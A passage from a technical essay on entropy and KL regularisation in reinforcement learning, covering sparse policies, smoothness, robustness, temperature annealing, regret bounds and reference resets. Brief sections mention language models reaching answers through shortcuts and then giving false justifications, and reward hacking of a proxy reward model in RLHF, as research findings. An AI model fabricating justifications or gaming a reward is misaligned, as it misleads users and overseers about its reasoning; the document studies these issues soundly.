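Epasto and colleagues construct one, the piecewise-linear rule, from a family of matrices. It is equivalent to drawing a cutoff at random between 0 and δ, discarding every option that falls short of the best by more than the cutoff, and choosing uniformly among the rest. With two options whose values differ by Δ, the better one gets probability 1/2 + Δ/(2δ), capped at 1. With three options at 0, 0.5δ and 0.8δ below the best, the probabilities are 72%, 22% and 7%. The rule never picks an option more than δ below the best, and its expected loss is at most δ/2, the average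 cutoff.

Sparse policies can also come from a different regulariser. Up to a constant, the earlier penalty of τ/2 times the sum of squared action probabilities is a bonus for Tsallis entropy, an idea that Li, Yang and Zhang (2019), in *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning*, trace to Lee, Choi and Oh. With any number of actions, it leads to the policy

π(a) = max{(Q(a) − θ)/τ, 0},

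where θ is the threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. Actions below the threshold get no probability. Li and colleagues explain when a regulariser can do this. The first sliver of probability on an unused action earns an unlimited rate of bonus under ordinary entropy, so the optimal policy uses every action, however bad. Under Tsallis entropy the rate is finite, and a bad enough action isn't worth it. As τ grows, more actions clear the threshold, until the policy is nearly uniform.

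The bound on how far regularisation moves the optimal value also depends much less on the number of actions, n, for Tsallis entropy than for ordinary entropy. The Tsallis bound is τ(1 − 1/n)/(2(1−γ)), which rises from 0.45τ/(1−γ) with ten actions to 0.50τ/(1−γ) with 1,000. The bound for ordinary entropy triples over the same range.

At a fixed τ, Tsallis entropy loses less reward. But a fair comparison should compare the rules' smoothness at the same loss, and the result depends on the kind of value error. In the next table, each rule chooses among 1,000 options with a setting that keeps its expected loss at or below 0.1. The middle columns give the largest total variation per unit of value change, so an entry of 5 means that an error of 0.01 can shift up to 5% of the probability.

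| Rule | Setting | One value changes | All values may change | Worst option it can pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy | τ = 0.0226 | 11 | 22 | Any |
| Piecewise-linear | δ = 0.2 | 5 | Between 20 and 37 | 0.2 below the best |
| Tsallis | τ = 0.4 | 2.5 | 1,250 | 0.4 below the best |

If only one value changes at a time, as in Q-learning with a table of estimates, the Tsallis policy is the smoothest of the three and the soft policy the least smooth. The order is very different when all the values can change together. Suppose 1,000 options have equal values, then half the values rise by 0.0004 and the other half fall by 0.0004. The Tsallis policy stops choosing the options that fell, which moves 50% of the probability, while the soft policy moves less than 1%. Epasto and colleagues use a similar example to show that the smoothness constant of policies like the Tsallis policy can grow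 in proportion to the number of options.

Their piecewise-linear rule avoids this problem, but it has no clear advantage over the soft policy when all the values can change at once. They prove that for such errors the smoothness constant of every rule must grow at least in proportion to log(n)/δ, even when policy change is measured in total variation. The piecewise-linear rule does better when the total size of the errors is limited, or when the measure of policy change gives little weight to many small shifts. An agent that estimates values with a neural network usually changes many estimates at every update, so the column for simultaneous changes is probably more relevant.

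Li and colleagues found that agents trained with Tsallis entropy scored consistently higher than agents trained with ordinary entropy at the same weight in four simulated robot tasks. But the same weight can regularise much less strongly under Tsallis entropy, so the higher scores may come from weaker regularisation rather than from the shape of the regulariser.

### A greedy policy's reward is already stable

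The case for paying assumes that abrupt changes of policy do harm. As far as reward goes, they do limited harm. Suppose an agent acts greedily on Q-values that are each within ε of the true Q⋆. If it prefers action a to the best action, the estimate for a must be at least as high. The true value of a can then be at most 2ε lower, since each estimate is off by at most ε. The agent loses at most 2ε at each step, so

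V⋆ − V^greedy ≤ 2ε/(1−γ).

The greedy policy switches between two actions only when their estimated values cross. Both actions are then nearly equally good, so the switch hardly changes the reward. With ε = 0.01, a single greedy choice never loses more than 0.02, however often the policy switches. A long run with γ = 0.99 loses at most 2, out of a possible 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

A little randomness can improve on this. Consider one decision between two actions. If the estimates favour the first by x, the second may truly be worse by as much as x + 2ε, and the soft policy takes it with probability 1/(1+exp(x/τ)). Maximising the product over x, including negative values, gives a worst-case loss of

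τ · W(exp(2ε/τ − 1)),

where W is the Lambert function again. This is lowest at τ = ε, where it equals ε, half the greedy policy's 2ε. Near a tie the soft policy hedges between two actions that it can't tell apart, so the errors can't make it choose wrongly every time. The benefit disappears at about τ = 5.4ε, and above that the soft policy has the larger worst-case loss.

| Policy, with value errors up to 0.01 | Worst-case loss |
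|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.020 |
| Soft, τ = 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Soft, τ = 0.1 | 0.032 |

In this simple case, smoothing on the scale of the value errors protects against wrong choices well enough to make up for the reward it loses. At τ = 0.1, the temperature that kept the tied choice near 55/45, it does not, so the extra smoothness is justified only if it has some other benefit.

### When behaviour matters apart from reward

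One answer, which Xu gives for language models, is that people may care about things the reward leaves out. A chess program can win in many ways and nobody minds which one it uses, but a language model's users read the text itself. Two responses with equal reward may differ in tone, length or the honesty of the reasoning they present. A tiny change in the reward model could then replace one kind of response with another without visibly changing the score.

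Xu interprets several published failures as jumps of this kind, including cases where models reach correct answers through shortcuts and then give a false justification. The mathematics shows that such jumps are possible, but not that ties between good and bad behaviour caused these failures. A reward that clearly favours the shortcut would produce the same behaviour without a tie.

Smoothness also does not make the policy choose well among options with equal reward. If an honest and a fabricated justification earn the same reward, a soft policy uses both, in the same proportion as the reference policy. It shifts between them slowly, which gives people more time to notice a problem, but it can keep using the fabricated one indefinitely.

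The same smoothness makes a policy harder to correct. Xu notes that a small extra reward can break a tie in favour of the behaviour that designers want, such as a shorter answer. Any positive amount is enough if the policy is an unregularised optimum. Moving a soft policy from 50/50 to 99/1 takes an extra reward of τ log 99, or 0.46 at τ = 0.1. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, an extra 0.46 is large enough to distort other choices.

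Errors can also compound. The bound of 2ε/(1−γ) requires the estimates to be within ε in every state the agent might reach, but in practice they are accurate mostly where the agent has collected data. A sudden change of policy can take the agent to states where it has little data and the errors may be much larger.

Small policy changes limit this risk. If two policies differ by at most ε in total variation in every state, their discounted distributions over visited states differ by at most εγ/(1−γ). *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) uses the factor γ/(1−γ) to bound the change in visited states by the change in a softmax policy's parameters. With γ = 0.99 the factor is 99, so a shift of 0.1% in every state can move up to about 10% of the visits. A shift of 5%, as in the tied example, is too large for the bound to exclude anything.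 Even a smooth policy therefore needs small changes in its value estimates to stay near its data over a long horizon.

This second answer supports small steps during training, but not necessarily a permanent bonus or a fixed reference. A penalty for moving away from the previous policy also keeps each step small, and it stops reducing reward once the policy stops changing. A permanent penalty can be justified only by properties that the reward doesn't capture or by value errors that persist.

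### Robustness to a changed reward

Advocates of entropy regularisation also argue that a random policy copes better when the world differs from training. This robustness concerns how much reward a fixed policy collects when the reward or the environment changes, whereas smoothness limits how much the policy itself changes when its value estimates change.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that maximising reward plus entropy is equivalent to maximising reward in the worst case over a certain set of reward functions. The idea is easiest to see for a single decision with a KL penalty to the uniform policy, which shifts their objective by a constant. Suppose an adversary can replace the reward r by any r̃ for which

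the average over actions of exp((r(a) − r̃(a))/τ) is at most 1.

The adversary can lower the reward of some actions only by raising that of others. The lowest expected reward it can force on a policy π is E_π[r] − τ KL(π‖uniform), by the same identity that gives the soft-optimal policy. This is the regularised objective, so the soft-optimal policy has the highest worst-case expected reward.

In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0 and τ = 1, the adversary's best attack on the soft-optimal policy is to set both rewards to 0.62, so the policy receives 0.62. Against a greedy policy, the adversary can lower the first reward to 0.31 by making the second, which the greedy policy never collects, very large. Compared with the greedy policy, the soft-optimal policy receives 0.27 less under the original rewards and 0.31 more in the worst case.

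How useful the guarantee is depends on whether real errors resemble the adversary's. If every reward could instead be wrong independently by up to ε, the worst case would lower all the rewards by ε. Every policy would lose the same amount, so the greedy policy would still collect the most. Randomness protects against a fall in the reward of the agent's preferred action relative to the others. The temperature τ limits the size of the fall that the guarantee covers, which with n actions is at most τ log n for any single reward.

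*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves, as a converse, that for any set of reward functions there is a reward whose entropy-regularised optimum is the best worst-case policy for that set. But the proof builds this reward from the logarithm of that policy, so finding the reward requires solving the robust problem first.

### Robustness to a changed environment

The guarantee for changes in the environment's dynamics is weaker. An agent has to train on a different, pessimistic reward to be robust for a reward r. This pessimistic reward combines the logarithm of r with the randomness of the next state, so r must be positive, and the second term is hard to estimate unless the environment is equally noisy everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine prove that training on this reward maximises a lower bound on the worst case. An agent that trains on r itself gets no such guarantee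 for r. They also note that the method may not be robust to the sets of disturbances normally used in robust control, which differ from theirs.

The size of the set is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode, so a larger entropy weight covers larger disturbances. The experiments are consistent with this. In one, a simulated robot had to push a puck to a goal when an obstacle that was absent in training blocked the usual route. The policy from ordinary reinforcement learning almost always hit the obstacle, while the entropy-regularised policy had learned many routes and often got around it.

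In another task, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search procedure looked for the most damaging displacement of the hole. Both kinds of policy nearly always succeeded when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the regularised policy solved the task, and at larger displacements neither did.

Adding random noise to an ordinary policy did not work as well. In a navigation task with penalised regions near the start, noise helped the ordinary policy get around a new obstacle but also pushed it into those regions. The regularised policy was less random near them and more random later, where mistakes lost little reward.

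Eysenbach and Levine also moved the puck partway through an episode and compared several entropy weights. All the policies performed well when the puck was not moved, but only the one trained with the largest weight also performed well under the larger displacements. In this task, a larger entropy weight therefore increased robustness without a clear loss of ordinary performance.

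## Temperature schedules and regret during learning

An agent can start training at a high temperature, while its value estimates are poor, and lower the temperature as they improve, which is called annealing. The performance loss from regularisation then shrinks towards zero. But some methods learn more slowly at a low temperature, and the agent may lose reward while it learns. Annealing also makes the policy more sensitive to value errors, so the policy loses some of the smoothness that regularisation was meant to provide.

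### Training error and regularisation bias

Sethi, Šiška and Zhang (2024), in *Entropy Annealing for Policy Mirror Descent in Continuous Time and Space*, split the loss of a partly trained policy π into two parts. In terms of rewards and a KL penalty, with V_τ^π for the soft value of π, the split is

V⋆ − V^π ≤ (V⋆ − V_τ) + (V_τ − V_τ^π).

The first bracket is the regularisation bias, which is smaller at low temperatures. The second is the training error, the remaining gap to the soft optimum. The inequality holds because V_τ^π is V^π minus a penalty, so V_τ^π ≤ V^π.

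In their model, an agent steers a randomly drifting state until it leaves a bounded region, and it knows the exact gradient of its objective. Its policy is the reference times exp(Z), rescaled, so Z(a) acts as a score for action a. As training time s passes, the scores change at the rate

dZ/ds = q − τZ,

where q is the value of the action under the current policy. The second term makes old scores decay, and a higher temperature makes them decay faster. The agent therefore sheds the effects of a bad starting policy more quickly. At a fixed temperature, Sethi and colleagues bound the training error by

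τ/(exp(τs) − 1)

times the divergence of the soft-optimal policy from the starting policy. At s = 100 this factor is 0.0000045 for τ = 0.1 and 0.0058 for τ = 0.01. The lower temperature reduces the bound on the bias tenfold but increases the bound on the training error more than a thousandfold.

For a single decision, q is the reward r, and the equation can be solved exactly. At a fixed temperature τ, the score is (r/τ)(1 − exp(−τs)), so the partly trained policy is a soft policy with a temperature above τ. The next table shows training on a choice between two actions whose rewards differ by 0.1, starting from the uniform policy.

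| Temperature during training | Loss at s = 100 | Loss at s = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0000045 | Practically zero |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 0.00018 | 0.0000045 |
| 1/(1+s) | 0.00064 | Practically zero |
| 1/√(1+s) | 0.028 | 0.0000048 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

Training without regularisation loses the least at both times. With exact gradients and a single decision, the decay of the scores only slows learning. Any benefit from annealing must therefore come from something this example leaves out, such as noisy estimates, exploration or the difficulty of approximating values with a function.

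### Schedules that reach the true optimum

Sethi and colleagues then choose temperatures that balance the two errors. If the total training time, S, is known in advance, a fixed temperature is enough. Otherwise, the temperature has to fall during training. The table gives their guarantees, omitting constants.

| Actions | Fixed temperature for a known S | Error at S | Falling temperature | Error at s |
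|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | 1/S | 1/S | 1/(1+s) | 1/s |
| Continuous | log(S+1)/S | (log S)²/S | 1/√(1+s) | log s/√s |

The rates for continuous actions hold, for example, if every state has a single best action in the interior of the allowed range and values vary smoothly around it. Without such a condition, the schedule 1/√(1+s) still converges to the optimum, but the theorem gives no rate.

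With continuous actions, the regularised gradient also matters for the proof. Without regularisation, the corresponding bound is 1/s times the divergence of the optimal policy from the starting policy, which is infinite when the optimal policy is deterministic. The proof can use the soft-optimal policy as an intermediate target because its divergence from the starting policy is finite.

The unregularised method can converge even when its bound is infinite. With a single decision and a quadratic reward, training at zero temperature gives a soft policy at temperature 1/s, which loses 1/(2s) per action dimension. The schedule 1/(1+s) loses about 1/s, and the schedule 1/√(1+s) loses about 1/(2√s). At s = 10,000 these losses are 0.00005, 0.0001 and 0.005. In this example, the schedule with the proven rate, 1/√(1+s), is the slowest of the three.

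Sethi and colleagues say it is unclear how to improve on the 1/√s rate when the training time is unknown. Lowering the temperature like log(1+s)/(1+s) reduces the bias, but their bound on the training error then shrinks only like 1/log s. They evaluated their bound numerically for schedules of the form 1/(1+s)^b. The best exponent b depended on the training time and was still changing at the longest times they could compute.

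Dong (2026), in *Randomized Optimal Switching Problem and Related Mirror Descent Flow*, finds the same log s/√s rate for an agent that switches a system between finitely many modes and incurs a cost for each switch. Although there are only finitely many modes, the bias is of order τ log(1/τ), as with continuous actions, probably because the agent controls the rate of switching, which is continuous. Switching immediately, as the unregularised optimum sometimes requires, would need an infinite rate.

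### A higher temperature when the actions have clear gaps

These schedules assume a bias proportional to τ, apart from logarithms. In finite problems the bias eventually shrinks like exp(−Δ/τ), and Müller and Cayci use this to justify a higher temperature. They consider natural policy gradient with step size η and k updates, where ηk plays the part of training time. Leaving out powers of τ, the total error is at most about

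exp(−Δ/τ) + exp(−ητk/2).

The first term is the bias and the second is the training error. They are equal at τ = √(2Δ/(ηk)), where both are exp(−√(Δηk/2)), so the error falls exponentially in √k. With the linear bound on the bias, the best temperature was log k/(ηk), and the guaranteed error was of the same order.

For Δ = 0.1, η = 1 and k = 10,000, the new temperature is 0.0045 and each exponential is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The linear bound gives a temperature of 0.0009 and an error of about 0.0009. The agent usually doesn't know Δ, but any temperature proportional to 1/√k still makes the error fall exponentially in √k, though with a worse constant.

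The powers of τ matter when the horizon is long. In the earlier problem with four actions, γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1, the exponential outweighed the other factor only at temperatures below about 0.0007. The new schedule reaches this temperature when ηk is about 380,000.

Müller and Cayci also prove that the same method without regularisation has an error of about exp(−Δηk), which falls even faster. Their result makes annealing look much less slow, but it is not a reason to prefer annealing when gradients are exact.

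The effect of the temperature τ on training speed also depends on the step size η. Each update multiplies the training error by 1 − ητ. At the largest step size the theorem allows, (1−γ)/τ, this factor is γ at every temperature. A high temperature therefore speeds up training only if the step size doesn't grow as the temperature falls.

### Annealing when the agent updates values

In value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation to all states in repeated sweeps, each sweep shrinks the error by a factor of γ at any temperature. *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes* (Smirnova and Dohmatob, 2019) allows the temperature to change between sweeps. If the temperature eventually falls faster than γ^N, where N is the number of sweeps, the values converge as fast as without regularisation. If it falls more slowly, the guaranteed bound on the error shrinks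 only in proportion to the temperature.

With γ = 0.99, the factor γ^N is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ after N = 2,000 sweeps, while a temperature of 1/N is still 0.0005. Slow cooling therefore greatly delays convergence, and here it brings no offsetting gain in speed. Smirnova and Dohmatob argue that it can still be useful for exploration, but their theorem doesn't determine how much exploration a given problem needs. In a small grid world with a cliff, the measured errors closely followed the predicted rates.

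Annealing has a clearer use when the agent approximates its values with a function, such as a neural network. In fitted Q-iteration, the agent computes new targets from the Bellman equation and then fits the function to them by regression. The Bellman step brings two value estimates closer together, but the regression can push them apart again, so the process may not converge.

van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness*, show how temperature affects this. Close to the soft-optimal values, the soft Bellman update behaves like the update for one fixed policy, which is stable if the regression gives each state and action a weight that reflects how often that policy visits it. Further away, the policy changes with the values and the comparison breaks down. The size of the stable region is roughly proportional to τ. At a high enough temperature it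 covers every function the agent might start from.

Their method starts there and cools in equal proportions. Going from τ = 1 to τ = 0.01 in ten steps, for example, multiplies the temperature by 0.63 each time. At each temperature the agent

1. estimates how often its current soft policy would visit each state and action, relative to the recorded data;
2. repeats the regression several times with these weights;
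3. starts the next temperature from the result.

If the temperature is lowered gradually enough, the result at each temperature lies inside the stable region for the next. The guarantee also requires that the function can represent the soft-optimal values and that the data cover the states the policy visits.

Lowering the temperature to zero would shrink the stable region to nothing. Van der Laan and Kallus therefore stop at a positive temperature and then switch directly to the ordinary maximum. This works if near-ties between actions are rare, because small value errors then seldom change the greedy policy. The final policy can reach the unregularised optimum, so regularisation stabilises training without a permanent loss of reward.

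### Regret under a fixed temperature

An agent that learns from live interaction also loses reward during training. At a fixed temperature, its ordinary regret grows linearly with the number of rounds T, because even the soft-optimal policy earns less expected reward per round than the reward-maximising policy.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that regret against the soft-optimal policy can grow with log T instead of √T. They first prove this for contextual bandits, in which the agent sees a situation, chooses one action and receives a reward, much as a language model answers a prompt. They then extend the result to sequences of decisions. The bound is proportional to 1/β, where β is the KL coefficient, and to measures of how complicated the unknown reward function may be.

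The slow growth comes from the shape of the regularised objective. If an agent plays the soft policy for slightly wrong rewards, the identity that gave the soft-optimal policy puts its loss on the regularised objective at β times the divergence between the two policies. For small errors this is about

(variance of the reward errors across actions)/(2β).

The loss is therefore proportional to the square of the error. With two equally good actions and β = 0.1, overestimating one of them by 0.01 loses 0.000125, and overestimating it by 0.02 loses four times as much. After n observations, a typical estimate has an error of about 1/√n, so the loss is about 1/n, and these losses add up to about log T. A greedy choice can lose an amount proportional to the error, or about 1/√n, and losses of that size add up to about √T.

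For bandits with K actions and no contexts, Ji and colleagues show that worst-case regret against the soft optimum grows at least as fast as (K/β) log T, and that an algorithm can keep it to about (K/β)(log T)². Both bounds rise as β falls, until β reaches about √(K/T). Below that, the regularisation is too weak to help, and the regret is about √(KT), as in an ordinary bandit.

### Converting one kind of regret into the other

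Ordinary regret also includes the bias of the soft optimum. By the earlier bound for any reference, the best regularised score is at most βD below the best reward, where D, the divergence of the best policy from the reference, is log(1/p0) for a success rate of p0. Therefore, over T rounds,

ordinary regret ≤ regularised regret + βDT.

With the upper limit of Ji and colleagues, the right side is about (K/β)(log T)² + βDT. Lowering β reduces the second term but raises the first. The best choice is β = log T · √(K/(DT)), which gives

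ordinary regret of about 2 log T · √(KDT).

With the best β, ordinary regret again scales as √T. Ignoring logarithms and D, this β is also where the logarithmic regime ends. No choice of β could do much better, because every bandit algorithm has worst-case ordinary regret of at least order √(KT). Ordinary regret can be logarithmic when rewards have clear gaps, but standard bandit algorithms achieve that without regularisation.

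The number of samples needed behaves in the same way. Under Zhao and colleagues' bounds, the agent needs a number of samples proportional to 1/(βε) to come within ε of the best regularised objective. To come within ε of the best plain reward, it can set β = ε/(2D), which keeps the bias to at most ε/2. The number of samples is then proportional to D/ε². Reducing ε tenfold therefore takes ten times as many samples for the regularised objective at a fixed β, but a hundred times as many for plain reward.

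Zhao and colleagues present their theorem as a step towards explaining why language models improve substantially with only tens of thousands of samples. The conversion suggests that the starting model, which serves as the reference, matters more. D is 0.69 if that model already gives a best answer half the time, and 13.8 if it does so once in a million attempts. A good reference reduces both the bias and the number of samples needed, whichever objective is used to measure performance.

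### Why a falling temperature alone explores badly

The simplest schedule for a bandit is Boltzmann exploration. The agent plays the soft policy for its current estimates and lowers the temperature at a rate fixed in advance. No single rate works well for all problems.

Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, another gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the temperature at round t is c/log t. Once the estimates are right, the agent picks the worse action with probability 1/(1 + t^(0.1/c)). With c = 0.1 this is 1/(1+t), and the expected reward lost over a million rounds is only about 1.3.

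But 40% of the time, the better action gives no reward on its first try, so its estimate is 0. If the estimate for the other action is near 0.5, the agent's chance of returning to the better action at round t is 1/(1+t⁵). From the third round onwards, these chances add up to less than 1%, so the agent will probably never try the better action again, and over a million rounds it loses about 100,000 in reward.

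Slower cooling avoids this trap. With c = 1, the chance of going back is 1/(1+√t), and these chances add up without limit, so the agent eventually corrects its mistake. But it still takes the worse action a fifth of the time after a million rounds. By then it has lost more than 20,000.

A single temperature is a problem because it applies to all actions, however often the agent has tried each one. The agent should retry an action that looks bad after one try, but not one that still looks bad after 10,000. The algorithms of Ji and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues therefore add an uncertainty bonus to each estimate before forming the soft policy. In the bandit case, the bonus is proportional to 1/√n for an action tried n times, so an action tried once gets ten times the bonus of one tried 100 times.

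At a fixed β, the policy's own randomness can replace an exploration bonus, because every action the reference can take keeps some probability. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) therefore assumes a reference that gives every action a positive probability. However, the guarantee can be much weaker without a bonus. Ji and colleagues list an earlier algorithm without one whose regret bound contains the factor exp(2/β), which is 7.4 at β = 1 and about 500 million at β = 0.1.

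### A moving reference averages out errors

A penalty for moving away from the previous policy, which doesn't bias the final policy, also changes the effect of errors. If the estimated values at successive updates are Q₁, Q₂ and so on, each update multiplies the previous policy by exp(Q/τ), so after k updates

π_k(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp((Q₁(a) + … + Q_k(a))/τ).

This is a soft policy for the average of all k estimates, at temperature τ/k. The temperature falls as k grows, without a set schedule, and independent errors in the estimates partly cancel. With a fixed reference, the policy depends only on the latest estimate, so its errors are not averaged out.

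Suppose one action is better than another by 0.1, and the estimated difference has a normal error with standard deviation 0.1. A single estimate gives the wrong ranking 16% of the time. The average of 100 independent estimates has a standard deviation of 0.01, which makes a wrong ranking practically impossible.

A new error of ε changes any log-probability by at most 2ε/τ, however many updates came before, so each update stays smooth even as the policy becomes nearly greedy. If the error repeats at every update, its effect can grow to 2kε/τ after k updates. A moving reference therefore limits the effect of passing noise, but not of a persistent error in the values or the reward.

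It also makes the agent slow to reverse a learned preference. If 100 updates each wrongly favour one action by 0.1, and later estimates correctly favour the other by 0.1, the agent needs 100 more updates to return to its starting odds. This resembles the score equation of Sethi and colleagues at zero temperature, where old scores never decay. A positive temperature makes them decay but also introduces a bias.

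Agents can also average values directly. Smirnova and Dohmatob, in *On the Convergence of Smooth Regularized Approximate Value Iteration Schemes*, analyse a common method that sets the new value to w times the latest estimate plus 1−w times the old value. The optimal values stay the same, but an exact update multiplies the error by 1 − w(1−γ) instead of γ. With γ = 0.99 and w = 0.1 this is 0.999, so training takes about ten times as many updates. In a small grid world with sampled transitions, stronger smoothing slowed convergence and reduced variation between runs. Like a moving reference, averaging makes training more stable but slower, and leaves the final reward unchanged.

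### Reference resets

Language model training sometimes uses reference resets, a middle ground between a fixed and a moving reference. The policy trains against one reference for a while, and then a copy of the current policy becomes the new reference.

If every stage reaches its soft optimum, the result is easy to calculate. The first stage multiplies the original reference by exp(r/β), and the second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again. After n stages the policy is

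π(y) ∝ ref(y) · exp(n·r(y)/β),

which is the soft-optimal policy for the original reference with a coefficient of β/n. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the reference succeeds once in a million attempts. At β = 0.1, the first stage raises the success rate to 2.2% and the second to 99.8%. Training against the original reference at β = 0.05 would also end at 99.8%.

At the optimum, n stages with resets produce the same policy as dividing β by n. If one works better in practice, the difference must come from the training, for example from stages that end early or from the limits of the network. Resets also remove the penalty's permanent performance loss, as annealing does. After a reset, the penalty no longer includes the distance the policy has already moved, so it can't keep the policy close to the model whose responses the reward model was trained on.

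In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) nevertheless find that resets can help with a faulty reward. They connect this with flat regions, where small changes to the policy's parameters hardly alter its expected proxy reward. If the true reward gives similar responses similar scores, a proxy that changes sharply between them must be wrong about at least one. Flat regions contain fewer such sharp changes, so the proxy should be more accurate there.

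In experiments on summarising posts, resets led to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate, and the trained models performed better. The theory behind this is less secure than the measurements because it assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, while a language model chooses among discrete tokens. The reward model can also be wrong in a flat region, for instance if it gives every response of a certain style the same undeserved high score.

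### Annealing gives smoothness back

Value errors of up to ε can shift at most a share ε/(2τ) of the probability in a soft policy with temperature τ. If τ falls from 0.1 to 0.001 while ε stays at 0.001, this limit rises from 0.5% to 50%. If an agent anneals τ to zero, its final policy can change as abruptly as a greedy one.

Lowering the temperature makes the policy more sensitive to estimation errors, but this matters less if the errors shrink too. Suppose the errors are 1/√t after t observations and the temperature is 5/√t. After 100 observations the error is 0.1 and the temperature is 0.5, and after 10,000 they are 0.01 and 0.05. In both cases, the errors can shift at most 10% of the policy's probability between actions. If the temperature instead falls like 1/t, it soon drops below the errors, and the policy becomes increasingly sensitive to noise.

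So the temperature can safely fall about as fast as the errors do. It can reach zero if the errors come only from limited data, but not if they come from a function that can't represent the true values or from a reward model with lasting faults.

Smirnova and Dohmatob propose another way to tie the temperature to the errors. They choose it so that the excess of the log-sum-exp over the maximum matches the overestimation from noise, and they estimate both in each state from the variance of the Q-values and the entropy of the policy. In their bound, an overestimate of size e and a log-sum-exp excess of size g contribute |e − g| + g. Setting g equal to e removes the first term but leaves the second, and the sum is never less than e. The error is then counted as regularisation bias instead, and the bound gives no reason to expect more reward.

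### Temperature floors

An agent can stop annealing at a positive temperature τ. The smoothness constant then stays at 2/τ, but the agent loses some reward in every later round, so its ordinary regret grows in proportion to time.

A sensible floor for the temperature is about the size of the errors in the value estimates that further learning won't remove. That temperature gave the lowest worst-case loss in the earlier choice between two actions. Below it, the agent follows differences in estimated value that may be only error.

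### Target entropy

Many implementations of soft actor-critic set a target for the policy's average entropy instead of fixing the temperature. They raise the temperature when the entropy is below the target and lower it when the entropy is above. This saves tuning, since multiplying all rewards by ten also multiplies the temperature by ten and leaves the policy unchanged.

An entropy target doesn't determine how much reward the agent loses or how sensitive its policy is to value errors. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between two actions, and its temperature is tuned to a target entropy of 0.325 nats, the entropy of a policy that picks the worse action 10% of the time. If the actions' values differ by 1, the temperature settles at 0.46 and the agent loses 0.1 in expected reward. If they differ by 0.01, the temperature settles at 0.0046 and the agent loses 0.001. In the second case,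 errors of 0.01 in opposite directions on the two values can reverse the order of the actions and change the policy from 90/10 to 10/90. At a fixed temperature of 0.1, the same errors would change it from 52.5/47.5 to 47.5/52.5.

The sensitivity is therefore greatest when action values are nearly tied, which is where a fixed temperature gives the most protection. In a large problem, one temperature is usually used for all states, so a near-tie in one state hardly changes the temperature. But if the gaps between action values shrink in every state, the temperature falls too.

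With continuous actions, a target entropy fixes the amount of noise in the actions. Under a quadratic reward with curvature k, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduces the expected reward by 0.005k per dimension, which is 0.005 for k = 1 and 0.5 for k = 100. At a fixed temperature τ, the loss would be τ/2 per dimension in both cases. Unless the agent lowers the target entropy during training, the loss is permanent, as it is with a temperature floor.

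### Separate temperatures for values and actions

A soft policy uses the same temperature to compute values and to choose actions. In the method Jhaveri and colleagues call temperature decoupling, the agent computes soft Q-values at a low temperature σ and acts on them at a higher temperature τ. Both temperatures fall to zero, with σ falling fast enough that σ/τ also goes to zero.

The method was motivated by a problem with the limit of ordinary annealing. Under suitable conditions, soft Q-values at temperature τ differ from their limit by an amount proportional to τ. Because the policy divides the Q-values by τ, this difference can still affect the policy as τ goes to zero. With a separate temperature σ for the Q-values, the effect is proportional to σ/τ and disappears as that ratio goes to zero.

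The limit is the reference policy restricted to the optimal actions, so with a uniform reference the agent chooses evenly among them. In the earlier example, two actions were equally good but one led to a state with more optimal choices, and ordinary annealing ended up choosing that action 73% of the time. With σ = τ², that share falls to 52.5% at τ = 0.1 and 50.2% at τ = 0.01. The guarantee requires the reference to give enough probability to the best actions at every temperature, which is easy to ensure with finitely many actions and harder with continuous ones.

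Decoupling also reduces the ranking errors of soft Q-learning. In the earlier choice between a certain reward of 1 and ten actions that each gave a reward of 0.9, an agent with an entropy bonus at τ = 0.05 took the worse option 57.5% of the time. If it computes values at σ = 0.005 and still acts at τ = 0.05, it takes that option 15% of the time, and its loss falls from 0.058 to 0.015. The policy responds to given Q-values as smoothly as before, since that smoothness depends on τ. Computing the values at a lower temperature also doesn't amplify reward errors, because a log-sum-exp doesn't enlarge them at any temperature.

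The drawback is that the values now assume the agent will act less randomly than it does. Suppose the second option instead leads to ten actions, of which one pays 1.2 and the others nothing. At τ = 0.5 the agent picks the good action only 55% of the time, so the option is worth 0.66 on average. With a KL penalty to the uniform policy and a single temperature, the option's soft value is 0.35, and the agent mostly avoids it. With values computed at σ = 0.05, its soft value is 1.08. The agent then takes it 54% of the time and earns 0.82 on average, compared with 0.93 for the agent with a single temperature. The disadvantage disappears as τ falls and the agent picks the good action more reliably, but a floor on τ would make it permanent.

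## Measured cost in control tasks and small test environments

Lowering the temperature never reduces the reward of a soft-optimal policy, so the best temperature would be zero if training always reached the soft optimum. In experiments, though, agents trained without regularisation often score badly. A measured score combines the reward lost at the regularised optimum with the effect of regularisation on training, and most experiments don't report the two separately.

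### Half a million runs in four small tasks

*On the Effect of Regularization in Policy Mirror Descent* (Kleuker, Plaat and Moerland, 2025) reports more than 500,000 training runs in small environments. In policy mirror descent, each update maximises estimated value minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from the previous policy. Kleuker and colleagues also added an entropy bonus with temperature τ.

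*On the Effect of Regularization in Policy Mirror Descent* trained agents on four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot), catching a falling object (Catch) and finding a reward at the far end of a grid (DeepSea). It tested all 841 combinations of 29 values of τ, from 0 to 1, and 29 values of λ, from 0 to 2,500. Each combination had five training runs per task, usually of a million steps. The scores are plain returns, rescaled so that 1 is the maximum (or, in Acrobot, a good result) and averaged over the four tasks.

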